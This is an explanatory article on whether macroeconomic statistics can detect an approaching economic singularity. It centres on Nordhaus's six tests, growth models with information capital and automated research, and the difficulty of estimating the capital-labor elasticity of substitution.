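# Testing macroeconomic data for an approaching economic singularity

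## What an economic singularity would be and where it would show

An economic singularity is a hypothetical turning point after which an economy grows far faster than any on record, and keeps doing so, because machines have replaced human labor in production. The term came to economics from mathematics and computer science. In 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with John von Neumann about technical progress so rapid that it seemed to approach a "singularity" in human history, beyond which life could not go on as before. In 1965 another mathematician, Irving Good, proposed a mechanism in which a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity would also surpass them at designing machines, so people would never need to invent anything again.

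In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, the Yale economist and Nobel laureate William Nordhaus (2015) noted that the computer scientists who took up the idea of a singularity had offered no explicit economic analysis of it, and he attempted one. He described the singularity as a boundary in the improvement of computing and artificial intelligence, beyond which growth rises sharply as one improvement sets off others across the whole economy. He dated it to the moment when economic growth passes 20% a year, a rate at which an economy doubles in less than four years, compared with 35 years at 2%.

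The 20% threshold is a convention, but other writers have chosen similar ones. Ajeya Cotra, cited in Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth?*, defines "transformative AI" as AI that makes world output grow by some 20 to 30% a year, about ten times the current rate. Forecasts from people in the AI industry fall on both sides of the threshold. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, the economists Moll and Imas (2026) cite 10 to 15% a year from Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, 30% or more from the essayist Leopold Aschenbrenner, and yearly doublings from the Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas. Their own baseline for the next 10 to 15 years is 4 to 5%, which they consider massive. Even the "extreme" scenario in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), in which AI does almost half of today's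 cognitive work by 2030, gives growth of only 15%. AI could therefore transform an economy without producing a singularity in Nordhaus's sense.

### Steady growth and accelerating growth

An economy that grows by the same percentage every year grows exponentially, so its yearly gains get larger in dollars. Most models of long-run growth assume this kind of growth, but a singularity requires the growth rate itself to rise. The table compares two economies that start at size 1 and initially grow by 2% a year. The first keeps growing at that rate, while the second's growth rate doubles every decade.

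| Years elapsed | Size with steady 2% growth | Size when the rate doubles each decade | Rate in the decade just ended, second economy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 2% |
| 20 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 4% |
| 30 | 1.8 | 3.9 | 8% |
| 40 | 2.2 | 17 | 16% |
| 50 | 2.7 | 276 | 32% |

The two economies are indistinguishable for the first ten years. After twenty years, the second is about a fifth larger, a gap that a run of good years might also explain. Its growth rate crosses Nordhaus's 20% threshold only in the fifth decade, when the economy is already nearly eight times as large as the first. Because the headline growth rate would settle the question so late, it is useful to look at other statistics as well.

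Mathematicians use "singularity" more strictly, for a quantity that becomes infinite at a finite date, which a rising growth rate does not guarantee. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) separates the cases by how the speed of improvement depends on the current level, A. If the speed is proportional to A, the growth rate is constant and A grows exponentially. If the speed is A log(A), the growth rate rises forever, but A remains finite at every date. This is doubly exponential growth, and the second economy in the table follows a stepwise version of it. If the speed is A log(A)², A becomes infinite in finite time.

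Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, use the strict sense of a singularity, which involves unbounded growth in finite time, and the model in *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) produces such growth. *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (2020) points out that Nordhaus uses the term more loosely, to mean a significant acceleration of growth, and does not distinguish finite-time from infinite-time singularities. In his growth model, the growth rate rises without limit, but output is finite on any given date. The looser sense is the useful one for reading economic statistics, because no real economy will ever have infinite output, while growth on each of the accelerating paths has to pass 20%.

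### The statistics

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the market value of everything an economy produces for final use in a year. Nominal GDP uses that year's prices, so it rises with inflation even if output does not. Statisticians divide nominal GDP by a price index to get real GDP. In discussions of a singularity, growth always means growth of real GDP.

The distinction between nominal and real output matters a great deal for computers. Suppose a country makes 1,000 computers in one year and sells them at $1,000 each, and ten years later makes 4,000 equally good ones and sells them at $250 each. Nominal output is $1 million in both years, but real output has quadrupled. If the new computers are instead twice as powerful, real output has risen eightfold when measured in efficiency units, which adjust for quality. A statistician who overlooks the extra power will record only a fourfold rise,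 and real GDP will leave out the rest of the improvement.

Labor productivity is real output per hour worked. It goes up when people work with better methods, and also when they simply have more equipment. Total factor productivity, or TFP, strips out the equipment. Economists compute its growth as a remainder:

TFP growth = output growth − (capital share × capital growth) − (labor share × labor growth)

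Suppose output and the capital stock both grow by 3% a year, hours worked grow by 1%, and capital receives 40% of income. Labor productivity then grows by 2%, and TFP grows by 3 − 1.2 − 0.6 = 1.2%. The remaining 0.8 points of labor productivity growth come from an increase in capital per hour worked. A burst of investment in machines can therefore raise labor productivity without changing TFP growth.

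The capital share in that formula is the part of national income that goes to owners of capital rather than workers. Nordhaus measures it broadly, as all income other than labor compensation, so it includes depreciation, mineral royalties and the earnings of people who run their own businesses.

The capital stock is the total of buildings, machines, software and other long-lived assets, and it too has two measures. The current-cost stock values each asset at today's prices, while the real stock measures quantity, with price changes taken out. The two can differ greatly for information capital (computers, communications equipment, software and, in some definitions, research and development), because its quantity may rise rapidly while its price falls just as quickly. Nordhaus uses the current-cost stock to measure information capital's share of all capital, and the real stock for the capital-output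 ratio, which is the stock divided by a year's output. In the 2015 draft he called the tests based on nominal shares perhaps the most useful, because errors in price indexes barely affect them.

### Why cheap computing does not by itself speed up an economy

Few prices have fallen as fast as the price of computing. Nordhaus (2017) estimates that the inflation-adjusted cost of a standard computation fell by an average of 53% a year from 1940 to 2014. Rapid growth in one technology is not enough to produce an economic singularity, since otherwise one would have occurred decades ago.

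The reason it did not is that GDP growth is an average of the growth of its parts, weighted by their shares of spending. Nordhaus puts computers at about 2% of consumption in 2000, with a price falling by some 10% a year relative to other goods. A sector of that size whose productivity rises by 10% a year adds 0.2 percentage points to growth. If its productivity rose five times as fast, it would add one point. The other 98% of spending goes to things like housing, food and haircuts, so overall growth depends mostly on how fast those sectors grow. The same problem applies to the inputs to production. The economy "does not run on bits alone," as Nordhaus puts it, because production takes labor, energy and materials as well as information.

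But the case for a singularity rests on these shares changing. If the 2% sector grew to half of all spending and kept improving at 10% a year, it would add five percentage points to growth by itself. Whether a sector's share grows depends on how buyers respond as its price falls. Its share rises if they buy so much more that their total spending on it goes up. If they spend the savings elsewhere, its share shrinks, and ever faster progress in the sector matters less and less. Quiggin (2026) argues in *The singularity and the knife-edge* that computing has been close to the border between these two cases for decades, with information technology's share of the economy roughly constant as computation got cheaper.

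Economists have long disagreed about what machine ability implies for growth. Herbert Simon, a pioneer of both computer science and economics, wrote in 1965 that computers would, within his own time, be able to do anything a person can do, but he did not expect them to accelerate productivity greatly. Nordhaus doubts that both predictions can be right, because productivity would very likely take off if computers really could do everything. He adds that "everything" is a lot to ask, since it includes laying hands on patients and reading bedtime stories to children. Moll and Imas are closer to Simon. They accept that an explosion in AI capabilities is already under way, but think double-digit growth is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years because AI will affect GDP with long and variable lags. Mathematical proofs and benchmark scores cannot settle the disagreement because they don't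 measure how much of the economy's spending and production has moved to machines. Economic statistics provide at least some evidence of that shift.

### Nordhaus's scoreboard and its three versions

When Nordhaus took up the subject, the more active debate among economists was about growth being too slow. Robert Gordon had argued that the great inventions were behind us, and Lawrence Summers that weak demand might hold economies back for a long time. Nordhaus wanted to examine the opposite possibility with the same sort of evidence. In the 2015 draft and the 2017 revision, he hoped his tests would allow economists "to keep a running scoreboard" on whether the economy was heading for stagnation, acceleration, or the steady growth in between. In the published article, Nordhaus (2021) wrote instead that the tests can give "early warning signs," a somewhat stronger claim, since a scoreboard records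 what has already happened. He concluded in all three versions that the singularity is not near.

The tests come from a growth model in which information capital can replace labor. Each test measures a quantity that should change if the economy is on the model's accelerating path. The set of tests changed between the first and second drafts.

| Sign of an approaching singularity | 2015 draft | 2017 revision | 2021 article |
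|---|---|---|---|
| Elasticity of substitution between capital and labor above one | not a test | Test 1 | included |
| Rising productivity growth | Test 1 | Test 2 | included |
| Rising capital share | Test 2 | Test 3 | included |
| Ever faster fall in capital-goods prices | Test 3 | dropped | not included |
| Accelerating rise in the capital-output ratio | Test 4 | Test 4 | included |
| Rising share of information capital in all capital | Test 5 | Test 5 | included |
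| Rising wage growth | Test 6 | dropped | not included |
| Productivity growth that official statistics miss | discussed, not a test | Test 6 | included |

The elasticity of substitution is the percentage change in the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by one percent. When it is above one, the input that gets cheaper takes a growing share of spending, and economists call the two inputs gross substitutes. The 2015 draft already treated substitution as the key question for a singularity, so making it the first test matched the list of tests to the argument. The mismeasurement test grew out of a section of the draft that replied to Hal Varian, Google's chief economist, who held that Silicon Valley was producing a productivity explosion that nobody knew how to measure.

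Nordhaus did not say why he dropped the other two tests, but both overlapped with tests he kept. He had noted in the draft that wages should grow at nearly the same rate as output per hour unless the elasticity is very high, so the wage test was close to a second productivity test. The price of capital goods is used to calculate the real capital-output ratio. A footnote in the revision still describes test 3 as being about prices, although test 3 had become the capital share.

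The draft also had a seventh test, on the demand side, of whether consumers were shifting their spending toward the goods whose prices fell fastest. Nordhaus kept the exercise in 2017 but no longer counted it as a test for a singularity. Such a shift cannot make growth rise without limit, because it can only pull the growth of the whole economy up toward that of its fastest-growing sector.

The 2021 article uses the same six tests as the 2017 revision. *Tracking the economic singularity*, from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, lists the article's indicators, and they match the six tests one for one. The article's data are older than its date suggests. In *Data and Code for: Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the archive Nordhaus deposited with the article, the newest spreadsheet dates from September 2019 and the one on capital stocks from June 2014, so the published tests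 describe the American economy before the present wave of AI.

The Stanford lab now follows twelve indicators in its Transformation Tracker, which first appeared in June 2026 as the Takeoff Tracker and is updated monthly. The lab kept Nordhaus's tests of productivity growth, the capital share and information capital. It left out the elasticity of substitution and unmeasured productivity, which it considered too hard to estimate regularly. It also left out the capital-output ratio because it expects that ratio eventually to fall rather than rise as a singularity progresses.

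## The growth model that tells the tests what to look for

Decades of rapid progress in computing did not speed up the economy, so a theory of the singularity has to identify what would need to change. Nordhaus does this with a growth model that has only two inputs. One is information capital, whose quality improves at a constant rate. The other is labor, which grows slowly or not at all and also stands in for every other input. Together they produce a single good. People consume part of it and invest a constant fraction in more information capital.

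Production depends on effective capital, meaning the stock counted in efficiency units. If the quality of machines improves by 10% a year and their number grows by 3%, effective capital grows by about 13%. Output growth is then a weighted average of the growth of the two inputs:

output growth = capital share × (growth in quality + growth in quantity of capital) + labor share × labor growth

With a capital share of 40% and a constant labor force, output grows by 0.4 × 13 = 5.2% a year. Strictly speaking, the weight on capital is the percentage by which output rises when effective capital rises by one percent. Economists cannot observe this weight, but under perfect competition it equals capital's share of national income, so the tests use that share.

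In this model, quality improves at a constant rate, so growth can accelerate only if the weight on capital rises or if people accumulate machines faster. Both happen when machines are good enough substitutes for labor.

### How the elasticity of substitution decides the outcome

Suppose effective capital per worker rises by 1%. Because capital is more plentiful, the price of its services falls relative to wages, by 1/e percent if the elasticity of substitution is e. Capital's income relative to labor's therefore changes by 1 − 1/e percent, or (e − 1)/e, which is negative when e is below one, zero when e is one and positive when e is above one.

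With an elasticity of 0.5, the number is −1, and each doubling of effective capital per worker halves the ratio of capital's income to labor's. Capital's share falls from 40% to 25% after one doubling and to 14% after a second. If effective capital keeps growing by 13% a year, output growth drops from 5.2% to 3.3% and then to 1.9%. Better machines add less and less to output because there are too few people to work with them. Eventually output grows only as fast as labor, and output per worker stops rising. Real economies have avoided this outcome because technology also makes labor more productive, which the model leaves out. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) puts that improvement at roughly 2% a year in the developed world since the Industrial Revolution.

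An elasticity of exactly one is the Cobb-Douglas case. The fall in capital's relative price exactly offsets the rise in its quantity, so capital's share stays at 40%. Output and the number of machines end up growing at the same constant rate, g. If machine quality improves by 10% a year and labor is constant, then g = 0.4 × (10 + g), which gives fast growth of 6.7% a year that does not accelerate.

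If the elasticity is above one, capital's share climbs toward 100%, and output becomes nearly proportional to effective capital. Machines then make more machines with hardly any labor. Suppose people invest a fifth of output, $100 of machines yields $50 of output a year, the quality of machines improves 10% a year, and nothing wears out. Investment is then $10 a year, which adds 10% to the stock. After about seven years, quality has doubled, so $100 of machines yields $100 of output, and investment adds 20% a year. After another seven years, it adds 40%. With the improvement in quality included, output growth rises from 20% to 30% and then to 50%, and it keeps rising without limit.

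The blog post *Failed Singularity Model* points out that, oddly, growth accelerates although the rate of innovation never changes. This happens because a constant rate of improvement applies to a growing part of the economy, which also reproduces itself. The acceleration does not require a constant saving rate either. Trammell and Korinek show that, under standard assumptions about how people save, saving would not fall fast enough to stop it.

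### What the simulation predicts

Nordhaus found the result surprising, so he ran a simulation to check that it was not a mistake or something that could happen only millennia from now. He assumed constant labor, a 10% yearly improvement in the quality of capital and an elasticity of 1.25. In the 2017 revision, growth exceeds 200% a year, the top of the chart's scale, after about 70 years. It passes 20% a year when capital's share of income passes 80%. The 2015 draft used the same assumptions. The simulation in the published 2021 article is probably the same too, because the article's data archive contains a simulation file that was last modified in October 2016 and has the same name as the one cited in the revision.

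If output is growing by 20% a year, capital's share is 80%, and labor is constant, the growth equation implies that effective capital is growing by 25% a year, because 0.8 × 25 = 20. Quality accounts for 10 points of that, so the number of machines must be growing by 15%. The link between an 80% share and 20% growth therefore depends on the assumed pace of improvement. If every rate in the model were half as high, the economy would follow the same path at half the speed, and growth would be 10% when capital's share reached 80%. Other economies could cross the 20% threshold at a different share.

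Wages in the simulation grow at an increasing rate, reaching 200% a year by year 80, even as labor's share of income vanishes. Both can happen because machines cannot fully replace labor, which becomes more valuable as machines become abundant. In Trammell and Korinek's version of the model, wages grow at 1/e times the growth rate of output, where e is the elasticity of substitution, if only capital improves and labor is constant. At an elasticity of 1.25, a 32-fold rise in output brings a 16-fold rise in wages, so labor's share halves.

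This prediction about wages is sensitive to how well machines can replace people. If they are perfect substitutes, wages stagnate however fast output grows. Nordhaus also considers an economy with two kinds of workers, in which machines perfectly replace the unskilled but not the skilled. Unskilled wages then fall along with the price of machines, while skilled wages soar. He compares the unskilled workers to the "lightning calculators" of the nineteenth century, people prized for adding up long columns of figures until mechanical calculators replaced them around 1900. The average wage could therefore rise quickly while many workers lost their livelihoods.

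Five of the six tests in the 2017 revision follow from this model. One checks whether the elasticity is above one, which is the condition for acceleration, and the other four measure the consequences of acceleration. The sixth, for unmeasured productivity growth, checks the data rather than a prediction of the model.

### Calculating the time by hand

The same reasoning gives a rough estimate of how long an economy would take to reach the 80% mark. Capital earns two-thirds as much as labor when its share is 40% and four times as much when its share is 80%, so the ratio of capital income to labor income must rise by a factor of 6. A 1% rise in effective capital per worker raises this ratio by (e − 1)/e percent, so effective capital per worker must grow by a factor of 6 to the power e/(e − 1). At an elasticity of 1.25, the exponent is 5 and the factor is about 7,800.

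The table gives the result for several elasticities, assuming that effective capital per worker grows by 13% a year, compounded continuously. The last column shows how much output per worker would grow over the same period.

| Elasticity | Required growth in effective capital per worker | Years at 13% a year | Growth in output per worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 360 million-fold | 152 | 177,000-fold |
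| 1.25 | 7,800-fold | 69 | 243-fold |
| 1.5 | 216-fold | 41 | 27-fold |
| 2 | 36-fold | 28 | 9-fold |

Raising the elasticity from 1.1 to 1.25 brings the predicted singularity 83 years closer, and as the elasticity falls toward one, the wait becomes infinite. Published estimates fall on both sides of one, so they cannot establish whether the economy is on a path to a singularity at all.

The 69 years in the table are close to the 70 in Nordhaus's simulation, but they measure different things. His figure is the time until growth exceeds 200%, the top of his chart, which happens some time after it passes 20%. The hand calculation also keeps the growth of effective capital at 13%, whereas in the simulation it speeds up as a richer economy invests more. An economy that started with a 40% share and followed the full model would therefore reach 80% sooner than the table suggests.

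The last column shows that an economy would be transformed well before capital's share reached 80%. In every row, output per worker grows by about 8% a year on average, which would be noticeable without data on income shares. Any early evidence from capital's share would have to come from the first few points of its rise.

The starting point has a more serious problem. With a 40% capital share and effective capital growing by 13% a year, the model economy is already growing by 5.2% a year, more than twice the usual rate in rich countries. This is because the model treats all capital as if it improved like computers. Most real capital consists of things like buildings and vehicles, which a strict reading of the model would group with labor. If information capital earned only 5% of income, it would contribute a more plausible 0.65 percentage points to growth, but the income ratio would have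 to rise by a factor of 76 to reach the 80% mark. With the same 13% growth, that would take 167 years at an elasticity of 1.25 and 67 years at an elasticity of 2. Comparing the share of all capital with the 80% mark, as Nordhaus does, therefore makes the economy look closer to that mark than it is.

### Land, minerals and energy

A model with two inputs also has no separate place for natural resources. Nordhaus argues that physical limits might not prevent a singularity, because the resources needed for each unit of output could in theory fall as fast as output rises. He gives the example of computing, where the energy needed for a given amount of computation has fallen by a factor of about ten trillion since the early computer ENIAC. Computing is a favorable example, though, since the energy needed to move goods or heat steel has never fallen at anything like that rate.

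Trammell and Korinek add a fixed resource, land, that earns a constant 5% of income. Machines that replace labor can then raise capital's share to 95% at most. Growth settles at twenty times the rate of technical progress instead of rising without limit. If technology improves by 1% a year, automation raises growth from about 1.5% to 20%, just enough to reach Nordhaus's threshold.

If machines substitute less easily for land, so that the two are gross complements (inputs with an elasticity of substitution below one), land eventually becomes the bottleneck and its owners collect nearly all income. Trammell and Korinek do not expect this soon. Natural resources account for less than 5% of income, with no appreciable upward trend, and humanity uses energy at less than one five-thousandth of the rate at which sunlight delivers it to the Earth's surface. The possibility still complicates the tests.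 Nordhaus's broad measure of capital income includes mineral royalties, so a resource shortage could raise that measure while slowing growth.

### Research that speeds up research

Growth can also accelerate without machines substituting for labor in production. Romer's *Increasing Returns and Long-Run Growth* models knowledge as an input with increasing marginal productivity, so growth rates can rise over time. In Nordhaus's simplified account of such models, an economy devotes a fixed fraction of output to invention. New knowledge raises output, which funds more invention. If invention has increasing returns, the growth rate tends to infinity.

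The difficulty is that these models predict faster growth whenever an economy does more research. Jones (1995), in *R & D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that the record of industrialized economies contradicts this prediction, and he proposed a modified version of Romer's model. The number of researchers has grown greatly, while technology has advanced at a roughly constant rate. Trammell and Korinek write the modified relationship, in essence, as

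growth of technology ∝ (research effort)^λ × (level of technology)^(−β)

Here λ measures how much extra research effort helps, and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as technology advances. If the researchers are human, steady progress requires ever more of them.

Automation changes this because technology can then increase research effort. If machines do the research, effort grows with the capital stock, which grows with output, which grows with technology. The growth rate of technology becomes proportional to the level of technology raised to the power λ − β, so growth accelerates if λ is greater than β. The ratio λ/β seems to vary a lot between fields. Trammell and Korinek cite an estimate by Bloom and colleagues of about one-third for the whole economy, far too low for an explosion. At that ratio, automating research would raise the long-run growth rate of technology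 only from a third of the population growth rate to half of it. But they also derive a ratio of about 5 for semiconductors, assuming that industry gained nothing from research elsewhere, and a ratio above 1 for the efficiency of AI software.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) works through a software example in which AI does all the research and λ exceeds β by 0.39. Software quality must double about 8.5 times before its growth rate is ten times as high. The example ignores possible shortages of computing power and data. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) breaks the condition for self-sustaining acceleration into three elasticities whose product must exceed one: the return to research, the response of research effort to AI capabilities, and the response of capabilities to more efficient algorithms. There is almost no evidence on the second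 elasticity, because studies of how much AI helps researchers rarely report results in a usable form.

Faster progress in software would still have to spread to the rest of the economy. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models a network of research sectors in which advances in one help the others and higher output finances more research in all of them. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, full automation of software research and 5% automation in other sectors produce a singularity within six years. Jones and Tonetti, whose work is summarized in *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), reach a more cautious result. Even if AI can automate tasks in both production and research, the tasks that still depend on slowly improving labor hold back growth when other tasks can't easily replace them. Davidson and colleagues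 find that such bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if automation advances fast enough, so the disagreement is largely about how fast machines take over the remaining tasks.

An explosion that began in research would affect the statistics differently from the one in Nordhaus's model. Productivity growth would rise, but Trammell and Korinek expect labor to probably keep a positive share of income as long as production still needed people. A flat capital share is therefore much weaker evidence against an explosion that begins in research than against one driven by replacing labor in production.

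### Substitution that begins late or in one sector

Nordhaus's model assumes a constant elasticity, but the elasticity could rise suddenly when machines become worth buying. Trammell and Korinek give an example in which a robot that can do any human job already exists but costs too much. Capital and labor receive constant shares of income, and wages rise with technical progress while the cost of a robot stays the same. Once wages are high enough for robots to pay for themselves, firms can replace a worker with a fixed number of machines, so capital and labor become perfect substitutes at the margin. A researcher who estimated the elasticity from data before that point would have found a value of one and expected steady growth.

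Another of their examples separates the production of machines from the production of consumer goods. Machines can build more machines without labor, but producing consumer goods still requires people and has an elasticity of exactly one. If the capital stock grows by 25% a year and capital earns 40% of the income from consumer goods, consumption grows by 10% a year, yet labor's share of that income does not change. Trammell and Korinek set this case aside because it depends on the elasticity being exactly one, but it shows that rapid growth does not necessarily lower the labor share.

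### Automation that runs on data

*Data-Driven Automation* describes a route to unbounded growth that is possible even when the tasks that make up production are gross complements. Within each task, machines and people are perfect substitutes, so firms use whichever is cheaper. The productivity of machines in a task depends on data, which accumulate whenever anyone performs that task, so workers help train the machines that replace them. Data have diminishing returns but never wear out.

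In the model, complementarity between tasks leads to nearly full automation, although it might seem to protect labor because the economy needs every task. Suppose automation stopped halfway. Machines would keep improving at the tasks they already did, and because those tasks complement the others, the price of using capital would fall relative to wages. Meanwhile, people would keep generating data on the remaining tasks. Eventually machines would be cheaper than workers for the next task too, and this would continue until machines did almost everything.

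With a fixed capital stock, the process is slow, and a long tail of tasks stays with people. Investment makes it explosive because more machines produce more output and therefore more data, which makes every machine more productive and further investment more worthwhile. Output becomes infinite in finite time, even if the returns to data diminish steeply. In Nordhaus's model, by contrast, the quality of capital improves at a fixed rate set outside the model, and growth accelerates only if capital and labor are gross substitutes from the start.

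The difference matters most for the elasticity test. At any given level of automation, the elasticity between capital and labor in the data-driven model equals the elasticity between tasks, which can be well below one. An economist could measure it correctly, conclude that labor is a bottleneck, and miss that firms keep moving tasks from labor to machines. Wages would not give the signal that Nordhaus's simulation predicts either, because they stagnate in the long run. Capital's share would be a better signal, because labor's share must go to zero if wages stagnate while output grows without limit.

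## Estimating whether information capital can replace labor

In Nordhaus's model, growth accelerates if the elasticity of substitution is above one. This is the hardest of his tests to carry out, and he recorded the result as ambiguous in the 2017 revision. Published estimates range from well below one to well above it, and much of the spread comes from assumptions about technology that economists cannot directly check.

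### Nordhaus's regression

Nobody can observe the elasticity directly, but it affects how income shares move as an economy accumulates capital. Nordhaus turned this relationship into a regression:

ln(capital income ÷ labor income) = a + b × ln(capital ÷ labor) + c × time

The slope b estimates the previous section's (e − 1)/e, where e is the elasticity, so e = 1/(1 − b). A slope of zero means an elasticity of one. The optional last term allows technology to favor one input at a steady rate. The method assumes that firms pay each input what it adds to output, and that the quantities of capital and labor don't respond to whatever disturbs the income shares.

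Nordhaus ran the regression on data for American nonfarm business from 1948 to 2014, with and without the trend. He also ran each version with a correction for errors that persist from one year to the next. These are the estimates in the 2017 revision, with standard errors in parentheses:

| Period | No trend | No trend, corrected | Trend | Trend, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1948–2014 | 1.08 (0.02) | 1.12 (0.09) | 0.66 (0.09) | 0.75 (0.13) |
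| 1948–1965 | 0.93 (0.07) | 0.97 (0.15) | 0.48 (0.13) | 0.54 (0.19) |
| 1965–2014 | 1.19 (0.04) | 1.27 (0.17) | 0.83 (0.16) | 0.85 (0.19) |

Adding a time trend lowers the estimate for the whole period from 1.08 to 0.66. Without the correction for persistent errors, the first figure is statistically significantly above one and the second significantly below it. At 1.08, a 10% rise in capital per hour worked raises the ratio of capital's income to labor's by about 0.7%. At 0.66, it lowers the ratio by about 5%, and a steady drift in technology has to account for the rest of the ratio's movement. Capital per hour has mostly risen since 1948, so the regression can't easily separate its effect from that of the time trend.

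This choice greatly affects the forecast. The hand calculation in the previous section treats all capital as if it improved like computers. By that calculation, the capital share would take nearly two centuries to reach 80% with an elasticity of 1.08, and about 65 years with 1.27, the highest figure in the table. With an elasticity of 0.66, it would never reach 80%.

In all four versions, the estimate is higher for the years after 1965 than before. This increase is consistent with an approaching singularity, but growing market power could also explain it. When firms gain market power, their extra profits count as capital income, which raises capital's share and the estimated elasticity even if machines have become no better at replacing people. Nordhaus makes his finding conditional on capital's share of income matching its weight in production.

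### Why shares and quantities cannot settle the question

The trend matters so much because a record of output, inputs and the marginal products of those inputs is not enough to identify the elasticity, however long the record is. Diamond, McFadden and Rodriguez (1978) proved this in *Measurement of the elasticity of factor substitution and bias of technical change*. The obstacle is biased technical change, progress that raises the efficiency of one input more than that of the other.

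Suppose capital per worker doubles and the ratio of capital's income to labor's rises by 10%. An economist who assumes unbiased technological progress will calculate an elasticity of substitution of 1.16. But other elasticities fit the same two facts exactly if technology also changed the relative efficiency of capital and labor.

| Assumed elasticity | Change in technology that fits the data | Effect of another doubling of effective capital per worker on the income ratio |
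|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Labor becomes 2.2 times as efficient relative to capital | Falls by 50% |
| 1.1 | Capital becomes 1.4 times as efficient relative to labor | Rises by 7% |
| 1.16 | None | Rises by 10% |
| 2 | Labor becomes 1.7 times as efficient relative to capital | Rises by 41% |

All four rows fit the past equally well but imply different futures. In the row with an elasticity of 0.5, better workers surprisingly lead to a larger share of income for capital, because when inputs are hard to substitute, the scarcer one gains income. If each worker can do 2.2 times as much, effective labor has grown faster than the machines it works with, so machines are the scarcer input.

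More years of data do not help, because each year adds one observed change in shares and one unknown change in technology. Nordhaus's trend reduces the number of unknowns by assuming that the bias has been the same every year. Leaving out the trend assumes that the bias has always been zero. León-Ledesma, McAdam and Willman (2012) show that a wrong assumption of this kind can substantially distort the estimated elasticity.

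Economists can get around the problem in two ways. The first is to impose more structure. In *Identifying the Elasticity of Substitution with Biased Technical Change*, the same three economists generate artificial data from economies whose elasticity they know, then check which statistical methods recover it. They find that estimation can work under certain conditions, and that it works best when the researcher estimates the production function together with the equations for how firms choose their inputs, and measures all variables relative to a common baseline. Methods that use a single equation, as Nordhaus's does, perform worse.

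The other way is to find changes in wages or capital costs that have nothing to do with the bias of technology. For example, if wages rise in one town because of a new employer in an unrelated industry, the response of local factories shows how easily they can substitute capital for labor. Oberfield and Raval take this approach in *Micro Data and Macro Technology*.

### Estimates for capital as a whole

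An economy's elasticity depends partly on how customers move between factories. When wages rise, factories that use a lot of labor have to raise their prices the most, and they lose customers to factories that use more machinery. This shifts the economy from labor toward capital, even if no factory changes how it works. Hendrik Houthakker showed in 1955 that an economy made up of firms that cannot substitute capital for labor at all can have an aggregate elasticity of one. Oberfield and Raval therefore combine the responses of individual factories with the movement of customers between them. Their 2014 draft puts the elasticity for American manufacturing at 0.7, and the version published in 2021 gives a range of 0.5 to 0.7.

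In 2014, Loukas Karabarbounis and Brent Neiman instead found evidence for an elasticity above one by comparing countries. Labor's share fell further where the price of investment goods fell further, and they estimated an elasticity of about 1.25, the same value used in Nordhaus's simulation. Their design has the advantage of using large, long-lasting price changes, but countries differ in many other ways that could affect both investment prices and labor's share.

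Economists have disagreed about the elasticity since the method was introduced. According to the review in Nordhaus's 2017 revision, Kenneth Arrow and his coauthors mostly found elasticities below one when they introduced this kind of production function in 1961. Ernst Berndt used different estimators in 1976 and got values around 1.2. When Robert Chirinko surveyed the literature in 2008, the weight of the evidence favored a value below one.

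More recent reviews pool the estimates statistically and allow for publication bias. An elasticity cannot be negative in theory, so a researcher who gets a negative or tiny number may assume that something went wrong and leave it out, but may be less likely to discard an implausibly large one. If small studies err in both directions but only their high estimates are published, the published average is too high. *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution* (Gechert, Havranek and colleagues, 2022) collected more than 3,000 estimates from 121 studies, with an average of 0.9. Correcting for publication bias and two features of study design reduced this to 0.3. One of those features was the use of differences between countries, which counts against the estimate of 1.25. Knoblach, Roessler and Zwerschke (2020) reviewed only the American evidence and put the long-run elasticity between 0.45 and 0.87.

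For capital as a whole, the evidence favors an elasticity of substitution with labor below one. *Capital Composition and the Declining Labor Share* treats this as a problem for attributing the worldwide fall in labor's share to automation, because cheaper capital should have raised labor's share if capital and labor are hard to substitute. But capital as a whole is mostly buildings, vehicles and ordinary machinery, and software may replace workers even if warehouses complement them. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) objects to using the aggregate elasticity at all because it combines too many kinds of capital to be informative about AI.

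### Estimates for information capital

Nordhaus's regression covers all capital, but his model depends on the elasticity of substitution between information capital and all other inputs. Few studies have estimated that elasticity. Nordhaus cites Dewan and Min (1997) as the main one. Their estimate was slightly above one, but too imprecise to rule out a value of exactly one.

Nordhaus therefore made his own calculation from the value and price of each type of capital. If the value of the software stock rises relative to other capital while its relative price falls, the elasticity is above one. The 2017 revision gives these results:

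| Type of capital | 1965–1989 | 1989–2000 | 2000–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 2.65 | 3.64 | 1.25 |
| Research and development | 2.96 | 387 | 1.93 |
| Computers and peripherals | 1.33 | 1.05 | 0.60 |
| Communications equipment | 2.05 | 1.08 | 0.60 |

An elasticity of 1.25 means that a 10% fall in the relative price of software raises its value relative to other capital by about 2.5%. With an elasticity of 0.60, the same fall in the price of computers lowers their relative value by about 4%. Nordhaus concluded that information capital had generally been a good substitute for other inputs, although information equipment may have stopped being one after 2000.

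That conclusion goes further than the calculation allows, because the calculation does not include labor. A company that replaces filing cabinets with a database raises software's share of its capital without replacing any clerks. If it instead dismissed the clerks and kept the cabinets in storage, substitution between software and other capital would look weak, even though software had strongly substituted for labor. The figures show how firms divide their spending among types of capital, so they cannot measure a parameter that depends mostly on labor.

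The calculation also attributes every change in spending to the change in price. Firms bought more software in the 1990s partly because the internet gave them new uses for it, and they would have bought more even if prices had stayed constant. The figure of 387 for research and development results from this problem. When spending rises for other reasons and the relative price barely moves, dividing the change in spending by the change in price gives a very large number that has little to do with substitution.

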